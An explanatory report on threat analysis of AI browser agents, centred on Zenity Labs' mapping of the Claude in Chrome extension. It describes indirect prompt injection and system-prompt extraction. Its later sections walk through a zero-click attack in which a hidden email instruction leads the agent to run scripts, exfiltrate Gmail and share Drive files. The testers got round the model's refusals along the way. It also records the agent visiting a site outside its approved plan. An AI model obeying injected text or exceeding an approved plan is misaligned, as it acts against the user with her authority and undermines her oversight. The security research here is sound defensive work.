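# How security firms analyse the attack surface of AI browser agents, and what they have found

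## What a browser agent is and what a threat analysis of one examines

A browser agent is an AI model that can read and act on web pages through a browser, by clicking, typing, opening tabs and filling in forms. The user gives an instruction in ordinary language and the agent works out the steps. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced its Comet browser in July 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas that October. Gemini in Chrome (Google), Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) and Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) add assistants to browsers people already had. For security purposes, these products differ from a chatbot mainly because they run inside the user's everyday browser and can use its logins, which usually include email, bank and work accounts.

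In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Kaul Sahib illustrate the change with two requests. A user who asks what a page says about London flights gets a paragraph of text, while asking for a flight to London next Friday leads to a purchase. Often the same software handles both, so a model that can act also receives requests that need only reading.

### From "summarise this page" to an answer

When a user opens a long article and types "summarise this page" into the assistant's panel, the software first has to convert the page into a form the model can process. It can take a screenshot. It can also use the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers already keep for screen readers, which lists headings, buttons and text boxes and leaves out decoration. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), written after a year of running such an agent in production, describes both methods. The outline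 is much shorter than the page code. One form field shrank from over 100 lines to a few. Each element in the outline is numbered so that the model can refer to it.

The software then assembles the model's input. In Vardanyan's design, the input starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and descriptions of the tools (functions the model can call). The rest is, in order, session details (such as the time zone), a list of open tabs, a compressed log of the conversation that includes the user's request, and the page itself.

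The model can now finish the task by writing the summary, which appears in the panel, or it can call a tool by returning a structured request such as "click element 39". Ordinary code, which Vardanyan calls the execution layer, receives the request, finds the element, clicks it in the live page and sends the model a fresh snapshot. The cycle repeats until the task is complete. A summary might need one tool call to fetch the text, or none. But all the other tools remain available to the model while it reads the article, unless the developer has written code that withholds them.

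*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent's log the interaction history and points out that whatever the agent read on one site can remain available after it moves to another. This is partly deliberate, because an agent that reads an order number in one tab and types it into a form in another has to carry the number across.

Limits on the agent can be set in code or in the model's instructions. Code enforces a hard boundary whatever the model decides. For example, the execution layer can refuse to click a button whose label contains "delete" unless the user confirms. A soft guardrail, such as a line in the system prompt telling the model never to delete anything, works only when the model obeys it. Vardanyan, who founded a company that builds browser agents, wants safety limits in code. He is arguing for his own design, but security researchers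 with no stake in it make the same distinction. Hard boundaries also have gaps, since a rule about button labels covers only the labels its author thought of.

### Built into the browser or added to it

Comet and Atlas are agentic browsers, which are complete applications with an agent built in. Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge are also built in, by the companies that make those browsers. Claude in Chrome is an extension that the user installs in Google's browser. Anthropic maintains the extension but does not control the browser.

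A browser's maker can decide what the model gets to see in the first place. In the design that Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, sets out for Gemini, Chrome keeps two lists for each task: sites the agent may read, and sites where it may also click and type. If a page embeds a frame from a site on neither list, the frame's content never reaches the model. A second model, which sees no raw page content, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. (Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the read-and-act list, so in December 2025 the published design was ahead of the product.)

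An extension's developer can use only the interfaces that Chrome offers to extensions, but those are broad. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) single out Anthropic's extension for particular caution because it can insert JavaScript into web pages. They also place Atlas, Comet and Gemini in Chrome, whose agents are built into the browser, among the more powerful and riskier products.

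Several of the published analyses concern extensions. *Claude in Chrome*, by Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, describes four interacting parts of an extension.

- The background service worker is a script that the browser runs out of sight. Google's *Develop* guide gives it the job of responding to events and coordinating the rest of the extension; in a browser agent it also keeps track of the task.
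- A content script runs inside the web page. It reads the page, changes it, and carries out the clicks and typing.
- The side panel is the strip beside the page where the user types requests and watches progress. It can stay open as the user moves between tabs, and Google gives it access to every extension interface in Chrome.
- A connection to the developer's server carries page content out to the model and brings the model's chosen actions back.

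Some of these parts deserve less trust than others. Google's *Content scripts* explains that Chrome keeps a content script's variables separate from the page's own scripts, but both work on the same Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's live representation of the page. A hostile page can therefore alter what the content script reads. For this reason, Google's *Message passing* tells developers to assume that an attacker may have written any message from a content script, and Google advises them to keep sensitive operations in the service worker. An extension can also accept messages from websites and other extensions, and each sender it accepts gives attackers another possible route into the extension.

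Google wrote this advice with hostile code in mind, so it only partly fits browser agents. When an agent summarises an article, the content script can work correctly and pass on a well-formed message containing exactly the text on the page, so checking the message's format won't stop an attack written into that text.

### The same-origin policy, and the person it assumes

Browsers already have a strong rule for keeping websites apart, the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's data. An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port, or roughly the protocol, the site's name and the numbered channel on which the server listens. All three must match exactly. Wang and colleagues list cases that fail, including the encrypted and unencrypted versions of one site, and the same site with and without "www" in front.

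Suppose a user has her bank open in one tab and a hostile site in another. If a script on the hostile site tries to read her balance, the browser compares the two origins, finds that they differ and blocks the attempt, even if she is logged in to the bank. It also blocks the attempt if the hostile site embeds the bank's page in a frame, unless the bank has explicitly allowed the two pages to interact.

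Now suppose she copies her account number from the bank's tab and pastes it into a form elsewhere. The policy allows this. Wang and colleagues class it as an authorised flow, because the user performs the transfer and knows about it. The browser therefore blocks transfers by scripts and leaves transfers by people to their own judgement. This assumes, as Zenity Labs describe it, that a human user is the trusted arbiter of what happens.

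An agent doesn't fit on either side of that division. It is software that can move data without the user considering each item, but it clicks and types with her authority, and websites cannot distinguish its actions from hers. The browser can't simply forbid an agent to cross between sites, because much of an agent's usefulness depends on doing so. Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another.

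None of this breaks the policy as written, because the hostile tab's script still cannot read the bank's page. But the hostile tab's content could lead the agent to read it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner observe that the separation between the two sites is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to being misled.

### Injected instructions and borrowed authority

The usual way to mislead an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker does not need to interact with the model directly. In the running example, the attacker adds a passage to the article, perhaps one that a human reader would not see, and the model receives it when the user asks the agent to summarise the page.

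Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this can happen because the system prompt, request and page all end up in a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Comet was an early example. Tom's Hardware quotes Brave, the rival browser maker where Chaikin and Kaul Sahib work, as finding that when a user asked for a summary, Comet sent page text to the model with nothing to distinguish it from the user's own words.

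Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The comparison is limited because a database has a strict syntax that lets a programmer mark where the command stops and the data starts, while a language model has no equivalent marker that it is guaranteed to follow. Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking in that the user is the victim, rather than the person trying to get the model to do something its developer forbids.

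Parker writes that an attacker can plant instructions in malicious sites, third-party content inside frames, and user-generated material such as reviews, so even a reputable shop's site can carry an attack. To reduce the risk, Google trains Gemini on known attacks, steers it towards the user's instructions over the page's, and scans pages for injections. Parker still calls the model that plans the agent's actions inherently vulnerable, and the admission is more credible because Google has a product to promote. Some filters claim to catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security, because an attacker chooses what to send and can keep rephrasing it.

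In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with some authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) notes that researchers now apply this older term to agentic browsers. A hostile page has no access to the user's mailbox, but the agent does, so an attacker who can persuade the agent doesn't need to steal a password or defeat the same-origin policy. Some familiar defences offer little protection for the same reason. The mail site, for example, checks that a request comes from a logged-in session, and the agent's request passes that check.

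Willison has a quick test for the risk of data theft, which he calls the lethal trifecta. An agent is in danger if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, because an attacker's text can then direct it to fetch something private and pass it on. Zenity Labs point out that general-purpose browser agents meet all three conditions almost by definition. Logged-in accounts hold private data, any web page may be untrusted, and loading an address or submitting a form sends information to whoever runs the site.

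The test shows what a fix has to remove. Willison found that vendors almost always fixed such flaws by blocking the way data could leave, which leaves the model as easy to mislead as before. Chrome's site lists narrow all three elements at once, and a further check limits the addresses the model writes to known public ones, since an address can itself carry stolen data. Vardanyan would go further and give each agent a short list of permitted sites, but it would then no longer be a general-purpose browser agent.

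But the trifecta covers only data theft, and an attacker can also make an agent empty an inbox or buy the wrong thing. That requires only that the agent reads untrusted content and has a tool that can take such actions. Developers usually guard against these attacks with an approval step, which requires the agent to get the user's consent before acting. Vardanyan warns that people who see too many such requests start to approve them out of habit.

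### How a threat analysis proceeds

A threat analysis is a systematic search for these problems. Analysts map the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can put something into the system or get something out. They usually work from a threat model, a written account of what needs protecting, who might attack it and by which paths. Procedures differ between firms but follow broadly the same order.

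A threat analysis begins by listing what needs protection (logged-in sessions, stored files, browsing history), the product's components, and the tools the model can call. The tool list matters most because it sets the upper limit on what a misled model can do. Developers don't always publish this list, so Zenity Labs starts on any new agent by extracting its system prompt, where it can find the tool descriptions and any soft guardrails the developer has written.

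Analysts then divide the system into trust zones, which are parts whose contents deserve the same degree of trust. The line between two zones is a trust boundary, where data or commands should be checked as they cross. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) divides Comet into two main zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers. The security firm then asked which tools carry data between them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the more general point that every tool moves data from one zone to another, sometimes in ways the designers never intended.

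Once analysts have mapped the agent, they look for places where untrusted input can influence actions taken with the user's authority. When a user asks the agent to "summarise this page", for example, the page-reading tool passes text written by a stranger to the model, which also holds the user's request and perhaps notes from earlier sites. The model then picks the next tool call, and one of the available tools opens a tab where the user is logged in. If only the model's judgement prevents the stranger's text from triggering that tool, the analysts have a candidate attack path. If code blocks the tool for this kind of task, they look elsewhere.

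A candidate path is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. The tester sets up a harmless account and a page under their own control, gives the agent an ordinary task and watches what happens. A success is a proof of concept, which shows that the attack can work but not how often. That difference is larger here than in most security testing because a model may respond differently to the same input. For the same reason, one failed attempt proves very little. Results also depend on the test conditions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner report using the latest stable versions as of late January and early February 2026, on one version of macOS. Products that update every few weeks may behave differently by the time anyone reads the result.

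Analysts then report their findings to the developer, normally before publication. Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied substantively, while OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt-injection attack. A vendor that receives many speculative reports has reason to want proof, but a missing boundary is a design fault even if no one has yet written the text that exploits it.

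Vendors' replies can be hard to interpret in other ways. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) covers flaws that Forever Security found in the browsers inside coding assistants, which are similar to browser agents. Anthropic declined a report that Forever filed on July 23 but accepted as valid one that another firm, Noma Security, filed a day later. Cursor, which makes one of the assistants, fixed its flaw within three weeks but never answered the researchers. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that no flaw exists, and a vendor that doesn't reply may still be working on a fix.

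The last step is a retest, which checks whether the fix closed the attack path or only blocked the particular text the researchers used. A developer can retest continuously. According to Parker, Google has automated systems that generate hostile test sites and measure how often attacks succeed after each engineering change. Outsiders have to repeat their tests by hand against the current version. If a published analysis omits this step, readers have only the vendor's claim that the fix works.

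### Who carries out the analysis

The same steps produce different kinds of evidence depending on who takes them and why. In a commissioned audit, the developer hires the analysts. Perplexity, for example, hired Trail of Bits to examine Comet's AI features before launch, so it could fix the problems they found before the public had the browser. The drawbacks are that the client pays the auditor and that readers generally see only what the two have agreed to release.

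Outside researchers can study a browser agent without an invitation from its developer. Much of this research comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, or from Brave, which makes a competing browser. Akamai's *9 Best AI Browsers of 2025*, for example, lists dangers and then says organisations must deploy monitoring, advice that suits Akamai's interests as a security vendor. A commercial motive doesn't invalidate a working demonstration, but it does affect which results a firm publishes, and firms rarely write about attacks that repeatedly failed.

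Academic measurement is better suited to showing how often or how widely something happens. Roesner and Kohlbrenner put the same set of questions to seven products. Wang and colleagues built test pages covering 50 combinations of data source and destination, tested five agentic browsers on them, and published their code and data so others could repeat the measurements. They relied mainly on synthetic pages to avoid touching real users' data. A failure rate from such a benchmark allows a fair comparison between products on the same pages, but it doesn't estimate how often a person browsing the real web would lose anything.

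## Zenity's map of Claude in Chrome: its tools and its components

Anthropic announced its browser extension as a pilot in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* date the beta release to all paying subscribers to 18 December 2025, and Zenity Labs published its threat analysis on 29 December. Raul Klugman-Onitza and João Donato, who wrote the analysis, call it an initial assessment. It mostly maps what the agent can read and do and where hostile content could get in. It reports one instance of the agent departing from its instructions but demonstrates no attacks. Zenity later demonstrated attacks on the extension, as SecurityWeek reported in August 2026.

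### Five general risks

Zenity Labs start with five risks that they consider common to all browser agents.

- Indirect prompt injection can come from anything the browser displays, including images, emails and social media posts.
- Destructive actions include emptying an inbox, sending email or moving money. With the right login, the agent could also shut down a company's cloud servers or wipe its databases.
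- Sensitive data disclosure covers cloud storage, internal chat and any other source the user can open.
- Lateral movement is the security term for an intruder's progress from one system to the next inside an organisation. It normally takes effort, but a developer's browser is often already logged in to the company's infrastructure, so the agent only has to open a tab.
- User impersonation means acting under the user's name, which does more damage if the user is a chief executive or a finance officer.

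The list mixes a cause with its effects. Injection is how an attacker gains influence over the agent, and the other four are things the attacker might then do. Destructive actions don't need an attacker, because an agent that misunderstands an ordinary request could delete the wrong thing.

All five get worse when the agent has the user's logins. The researchers complain that the extension is always logged in wherever the user is, with no setting to change this. Users can still limit the exposure by running the extension in a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts, as Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends. This makes the extension less useful, since Anthropic promotes it partly for its ability to work with a user's existing logins.

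### What the system prompt reveals

Zenity Labs' researchers began by extracting the system prompt, as they do with any new agent. It contained the list of tools and several sections meant to harden the agent against injection and unwanted behaviour. The researchers class these sections as soft boundaries, which a skilled attacker can get past. Anthropic had named improved system prompts as one safeguard in its pilot announcement, alongside site permissions and confirmations for risky actions.

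In an unofficial copy of the prompt, dated 21 December 2025 and hosted on the documentation site Mintlify, safety rules always take precedence over the user's requests, and the rules against injection are labelled "immutable". The copy's origin is unclear, and it may not match what Zenity saw. If the copy is accurate, the "immutable" label is still only a soft guardrail.

Extraction is worse at finding hard boundaries. A system prompt may mention them, but the code that enforces them is elsewhere, so an analyst who reads mainly the prompt will tend to find soft guardrails. About two months after Zenity's analysis, the GitHub user sshh12 read the extension's source code. *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (sshh12, 2026) describes several limits enforced in code. The extension looks up each site's risk category on Anthropic's servers and refuses to open some sites. It checks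 permissions before a tool runs. Before a click or keystroke, it confirms that the tab is still on the site where the action was supposed to happen. These checks may have changed since December, but Zenity's heading "Soft Guardrails Everywhere" looks too strong.

Anthropic's help pages don't always make clear whether a limit is enforced by code or depends on a model's judgement. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists making purchases and "completing instructions from emails or web content" among the prohibited actions. Code could block a known checkout page, but it can't easily distinguish an instruction in an email from one given by the user, so the second rule probably relies on the model. The rule on purchases is also uncertain, because *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says Claude asks before it makes a purchase, which implies that it can make one.

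### How accurate extracted prompts are

Zenity Labs do not explain how they obtained the prompt, and the method affects its accuracy. A copy of what the software sends to the model would be exact, but a model asked for its instructions may omit parts, paraphrase them or make them up.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that questioned 41 commercial models about their system prompts. They report success with all 41, but they counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts and different approaches produced similar answers. They graded only 2% of the extractions as verbatim. Another 29% were detailed reconstructions with specific rules, and 68% gave little more than the model's identity and generic principles. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, so a model's description of itself can be wrong even on a basic point.

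The results were better in some cases where the researchers had a real prompt for comparison. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they compared the extracted prompt with text recovered from the installed software, and it scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. The average across five deployed assistants was about 0.70. The score compares whole texts, so this does not mean that 70% of the rules were right. In controlled tests, agreement between attempts correlated closely with accuracy. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure only agreement when a model's real prompt is unknown, and a model can produce the same false text repeatedly.

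Browser agents' system prompts are probably among the harder ones to extract. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of 4,000 or more tokens with tool descriptions and safety rules. An existing extraction method recovered less of the prompt as complexity rose, and even less when it could see only the model's final answer. They used GPT-4o, an old model, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

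Li and colleagues also show how a similarity score can mislead. One original prompt told an agent to access the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version telling the agent to refuse to do so scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, because nearly all the words matched. A version with the right meaning in a different format scored 27. They also extracted the prompt of a warehouse bot and recovered all three of its tools, for a perfect score on key terms. But the extracted text also told the bot to consider supplier reliability and regulatory compliance, which were not in the original. A threat analyst could miss a real attack path if the extracted prompt omits a tool, or look for one that doesn't exist if it invents a tool.

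Comparing copies from different people helps only a little. *AISPA* (2026) examined 88 collected prompts and found that 50 had a match for the same product in another repository, but only 22 of those overlapped with their match by more than 70%. Some differences came from what people chose to save. One copy of the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 ran to 102,000 characters and another to 237,000, because the longer one included full tool descriptions. Two copies of GPT-5's prompt overlapped by only 26% because they were extracted on different dates with different tools switched on. Official releases do not resolve these differences either, since *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) found that a vendor's published text was much shorter than the matching leaked text.

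### Checking the prompt against the product

An extension's code is stored on the user's computer, where anyone can read it. sshh12 counted 21 tools in version 1.0.56, including all seven that Zenity discusses. This is good support for this part of Zenity's analysis, although it comes from one pseudonymous person's reading of a later version.

The installed files are less useful for finding the prompt's wording because, according to sshh12, the extension fetches the prompt from Anthropic's server and then adds details such as the open tabs. Anthropic can change the wording without releasing a new version of the extension, so any quotation from the prompt needs a date. The extension also has a quick mode that replaces the usual tool definitions with a compact set of commands, so a prompt captured in that mode could look quite different from the standard one.

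The permissions that the extension requests from Chrome are another check on Zenity's map. Zenity Labs name activeTab and scripting, along with access to page content. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists fifteen permissions, including scripting and debugger but not activeTab. An archived copy from March 2026, titled *Getting started with Claude in Chrome*, lists the same fifteen. The December version may have differed, and a help page is weaker evidence than the extension's manifest, the file that declares its permissions.

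The discrepancy matters because the debugger permission is much more powerful than activeTab. ActiveTab gives an extension temporary access to the tab where the user invokes it. According to Anthropic, debugger lets Claude control the browser by clicking, typing and taking screenshots. If the extension already had the debugger permission in December, Zenity's short description of its permissions understated what it could do.

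Analysts can also watch the agent. If it lists a page's network requests when asked, it has a tool for doing so, even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Watching is less useful for proving that a tool is absent, because the agent may have a tool and not use it. For the debugging tools, analysts also have Anthropic's own account. According to its release notes for 18 December, Claude can read console errors, network requests and the state of the page.

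### Tools that read the page

Zenity describes three ways the model can see an article that a user asks the agent to summarise. Zenity says the output of these methods most needs protection against injection.

The read_page tool returns the page's accessibility tree. sshh12 reports that by default the output includes elements not visible on the page, up to a limit of 50,000 characters. A person checking the page by eye could therefore miss text that reached the model. In a logged-in session, the tool also returns content from the user's accounts, such as the subject lines in a mailbox or the fields in a payment form.

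The get_page_text tool extracts plain text and suits long articles. It looks for the part of the page most likely to hold the main text and leaves out most of the rest. This excludes some of the places where an attacker could plant text, but not the body of an article or an open email.

A tool called computer takes screenshots, moves the mouse, clicks and types. Screenshots let the model read charts, images and anything else that the page's text does not capture, but an attacker can put instructions in an image too. Screenshots also collect information that the task doesn't need, such as a bank balance in the corner of the page. Anthropic warns that whatever is visible in a tab where Claude is working becomes part of the conversation. According to sshh12, the extension requires read permission for a screenshot, and clicking and typing each require their own permission.

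### Tools made for developers

Zenity Labs is most concerned about the tools Anthropic added to help software developers find out why a web page isn't working. These tools are available on ordinary pages, including to users who have never debugged anything.

With read_network_requests, the model can list the requests a tab has made to servers. A single page may make dozens, for images, data and advertising. The tool omits headers, which normally carry login cookies, and message bodies, which normally carry passwords. Zenity warns that the list can still expose session identifiers, private IDs and OAuth tokens (the keys that let one service act for a user at another). A request's address can itself contain a secret. For example, a password-reset link works for anyone who has it, and so do many links to shared documents. How much the tool would reveal therefore depends on how each site builds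 its addresses. Zenity gives no example from a real site and no estimate of how common the problem is.

The read_console_messages tool reads the browser console, a log where a page's code records errors and other notes. Programmers sometimes leave account details or internal identifiers there, assuming that only a developer will look. Zenity Labs point out that this assumption no longer holds if the model, or an attacker directing it, can read the log. A hostile page could also use the console to put text in front of the model, because the page's own scripts write to it. Zenity does not mention this risk. sshh12 found that the tool returns messages from the current domain only, 100 at a time by default.

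The JavaScript tool is the most powerful of the three. It runs code in the open page, where it can read and change the page's contents and send requests to the site with the user's cookies. Zenity calls the tool "XSS-as-a-service", after cross-site scripting (XSS), an attack in which someone gets a script to run inside another party's website and the browser treats it as the site's own. Roesner and Kohlbrenner were also worried about the tool's ability to run code in the page.

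The comparison is fair about the consequences, but the attack would work somewhat differently. In ordinary XSS, the attacker's script runs automatically once it is in the page. Here the attacker first has to get the model to write or run the code, and the extension can check for permission before the model does so. The same-origin policy still confines the script to one site, although the agent can open another tab and run a second script there. It is unclear how strong the permission check is, because sshh12's table of permission types lists none for JavaScript, the console or network requests.

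Press coverage overstated the evidence. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* reported that the researchers had demonstrated how Claude could be tricked into running JavaScript, but the December analysis describes no such trick. It shows that the JavaScript tool exists and explains why it is dangerous.

The agent uses the seventh tool, update_plan, to ask for the user's approval. The tool produces a short description of what the agent intends to do and a list of the sites it expects to visit, which the side panel shows to the user. Unlike the other six tools, update_plan does not read or change web pages, but once the user accepts the plan, the agent can do a lot without asking again.

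Zenity does not discuss the other fourteen tools in sshh12's list. Some are harmless, such as the one that resizes the window, but others would belong in a full analysis. One uploads files from the user's computer to a web page, which is a direct way for data to leave. Another runs saved shortcuts, so an earlier set of instructions can start a new task.

### The four components and the boundaries between them

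Zenity Labs treat each of the extension's four components as a separate trust boundary. The table shows what crosses each one. Entries in italics are inferred from Google's advice to extension developers, Anthropic's help pages and sshh12's reading of the code, and the rest come from Zenity's description.

| Component | What crosses the boundary | Who could influence it | Authority on the far side |
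|---|---|---|---|
| Content scripts, inside the web page | Page content goes out to the extension, and clicks and form entries come in | Anyone whose text or images the page displays, including people who send email or post on social media | The user's login on that site |
| Background service worker | *Messages from content scripts and the side panel, including page content* | *The page's authors, and any hostile code that takes over a content script* | Control of the agent's task and its stored state; *use of the extension's Chrome permissions* |
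| Side panel | The user's goal goes in, and plans and progress come out for the user to check | The user; *indirectly, a page's authors, if the model reads their text before it writes a plan* | *Consent for the agent to act on the sites in the plan* |
| Connection to Anthropic's server | Page content goes out, and the model's chosen actions come back | Anyone whose content reaches the model; *Anthropic, which supplies the system prompt* | Choice of the next action in a logged-in browser |

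An article might contain a planted instruction to open the user's webmail. The content script copies the text accurately, the service worker receives a well-formed message, and the connection carries it to the model. Every component has worked as designed, and the attacker has gained nothing yet. If the model follows the planted instruction, it sends back a well-formed command to open the mail site, and the attacker's text has become a command with the user's authority. The best place for a hard boundary is therefore on the return trip, where the extension's code can compare the command with what the user has allowed, without having to work out why the model chose it.

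The source code doesn't entirely match Zenity's account of what each component does. Zenity Labs says the service worker directs the agent and content scripts carry out the clicks. In the version that sshh12 examined, the side panel runs the main loop, which assembles the prompt, calls the model, checks permissions and starts each tool. Clicks and keystrokes go through Chrome's debugging interface, while scripts injected into the page read its structure and fill in form fields. Anthropic may have reorganised the extension between December and March, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The broad boundaries between components hold either way, but an analyst looking for the code that checks an action would need to know which component contains it.

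Zenity's map also leaves out the extension's connection to Anthropic's desktop app and Claude Code. From 18 December, users could start a task in either program and have the extension carry it out, so commands can reach the browser tools from outside Chrome. Other researchers later found flaws in how the extension checks the messages it receives.

The table describes the extension as it was around the end of 2025. It would need another row today because, for most subscribers, the side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks across files and applications. Anthropic says these sessions belong to the user's account rather than to one computer, and that the user's connectors (links to other services) also work in the panel. A conversation that includes a page's contents can therefore be reopened on another device, and the agent may be able to reach private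 data beyond what is open in the browser.

### The plan and the visit to Wikipedia

The extension offered two modes when Zenity examined it. "Act without asking" let the agent work freely. "Ask before acting" required it to submit a plan through update_plan at the start of every interaction. Ideally, the agent would also submit a new plan if it needed to do something the first one did not cover.

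The researchers tested the second mode by asking Claude to summarise a page. Claude presented a simple plan, then also visited Wikipedia, which the plan hadn't mentioned. Zenity Labs describe the agent as acting in good faith and don't suggest that anyone had planted an instruction. They are concerned that the plan did not restrict the agent to what the user had approved.

Anthropic's permissions guide, by contrast, states that Claude will use only the websites listed in the plan and will ask before deviating from it. sshh12's account of the March code is closer to Anthropic's. Approving a plan authorises the listed sites in advance, and the extension has a separate type of permission for moving between domains, so it should have asked before visiting an unlisted site. The December version may have lacked that check, or the tester may have given Wikipedia standing permission earlier, which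 would have allowed the visit even though the site wasn't in the plan. Zenity's write-up does not establish which explanation is right.

Even a reliable check on sites would enforce only part of the plan. Code can compare an address with a list of approved sites, but the rest of the plan is a few phrases describing the agent's approach, and no simple rule can decide whether a particular click falls under "summarise the page's content". On an approved site, the user relies mostly on the model to follow the approach it described.

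Zenity describes one demonstration and does not say how many attempts it made. The demonstration shows that the plan did not strictly limit the agent on that occasion, but not how often the agent strays. Measuring that would require running the same requests many times on a range of pages. The detour was also to a harmless site, Wikipedia. Anthropic states that Claude asks before it opens a financial site, so a detour to a bank might have triggered a check. Still, the approval step is supposed to stop an agent that has been misled, and it is worrying that an agent could get past it without being misled.

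Like Vardanyan, Zenity Labs expected users to tire of approving plans, and thought they might switch to the permissive mode. Anthropic has since reduced the number of approval requests. "Ask before acting" is now called "Manually approve", and the Cowork side panel starts in a new mode, "Automatically approve". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes trained detectors that scan what the tools return for signs of injection, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. The classifier falls somewhere between a soft guardrail and a hard boundary, because the agent can't simply ignore its decision, but that decision is still a model's judgement and can be wrong.

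Anthropic tested these defences with attacks written by professional red-teamers, who are hired to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. Of the attacks that reached the model, 3.8% succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on its own and none succeeded with the detectors and classifier running. Against another model, Claude Fable 5, 0.3% succeeded with both defences running. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure resistance to deliberate attacks, not how often the agent departs from an approved plan when nobody is attacking it, as it did in Zenity's test.

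## From map to attack: Zenity's tests of Claude in Chrome

Zenity Labs reported a working attack on the extension to Anthropic on 27 December 2025, two days before their threat analysis appeared. Details of the attack came out on 5 August 2026, when Zenity's researchers also gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

The attack chain in Zenity Labs' August write-up starts with one hostile email and ends with the attacker inside the victim's Gmail, Google Drive, Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts. It covers four of the five general risks on the December map: indirect prompt injection, data disclosure, lateral movement and impersonation. It includes no destructive action, though the attacker gains the right to edit the victim's files. Of the three developer tools that had worried Zenity, the chain uses only the one that runs JavaScript. The warnings about network requests and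 console messages are still untested.

### One email and an ordinary request

The researchers first asked Claude directly to run a script on an open page, and a pop-up box appeared. Security testers traditionally use such a box as harmless proof that code has run. This was not yet an attack, because the user had asked Claude to run the script.

They then sent an email to their test victim's Gmail inbox. It looked like a friendly invitation to coffee but contained hidden instructions for the model. The victim never opened it. When she asked Claude to summarise her latest emails, Claude read this one along with the others, and the same pop-up appeared. Zenity call the chain zero-click because the victim only made a routine request.

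Claude should have kept the user's request separate from the text of a stranger's email. Anthropic knew about this danger and, in a November 2025 post on its defences, described a very similar attack, in which a supposed vendor inquiry contains instructions in white text to forward confidential emails before drafting the replies the user wanted. Anthropic had trained its models to resist such instructions, so the demonstration is evidence that the training could fail, at least with this email.

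The next boundary lies between the model's decision to run code and the browser running it. Claude refused scripts that obviously read page data or contacted a server, and the researchers had to get around these refusals before they could run anything beyond a pop-up. But a refusal by the model is a soft guardrail, and no hard boundary stopped the code once the model had accepted it. Zenity tested both of the extension's modes and found that the approval step did not reliably contain the attack.

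### Why it resembles universal cross-site scripting

In ordinary cross-site scripting, the attacker needs a flaw in a particular website. For example, a flaw in a shop's review page lets the attacker run code on the shop's website, but not on the website of the victim's bank. The shop can also fix the flaw itself.

Universal cross-site scripting uses a flaw in the browser or an extension to run an attacker's code on whatever site the victim has open. Even a carefully built site is exposed, and its owners cannot fix the flaw. Zenity Labs applies the term to Claude in Chrome because the extension's JavaScript tool works on any domain. The attacker's script could run in Gmail with the victim's login without any flaw in Gmail itself.

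The attacker can reach much the same things as with a classic flaw of this kind, but a classic flaw works every time, while this attack has to get past a model that may refuse. In its account, Zenity doesn't name the model it attacked or say how many attempts failed. The remedy also differs, because a browser maker can usually correct a coding mistake without removing a feature, whereas here the feature itself lets the attacker run code. In *PleaseFix*, the summary of a conference talk, Bargury (2026) calls script execution on any site a design choice, not a vulnerability. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, means this as criticism. He argues that browser agents are throwing away protections that took decades to build.

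### Gmail and Google Drive

Once the attacker's script was running in the Gmail tab, it collected the victim's messages, including their full text, and sent them to a server that the researchers controlled. Gmail answered the script's requests because they came from the victim's own browser and carried her login cookies. Nothing stopped the script from sending private data to an unknown server. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because it mainly limits what a script can read from other sites and does much less to limit what it can send. Claude then produced the summary the victim had asked for, so she had no reason to suspect a theft.

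The agent next opened Google Drive, where another script gave the attacker's account edit access to every file. The task was to summarise emails, so the agent had no reason to open Drive. The boundary that failed this time was the one between the sites the task needed and the other sites where the victim was logged in.

Stealing the inbox gives the attacker only the emails in it at the time, but sharing the files gives him lasting access. Zenity Labs point out that he keeps this access even if the victim changes her password, closes all sessions and resets two-factor authentication. He reads the files from his own account, so changes to her login don't affect him. To end his access, she would have to notice the sharing and undo it.

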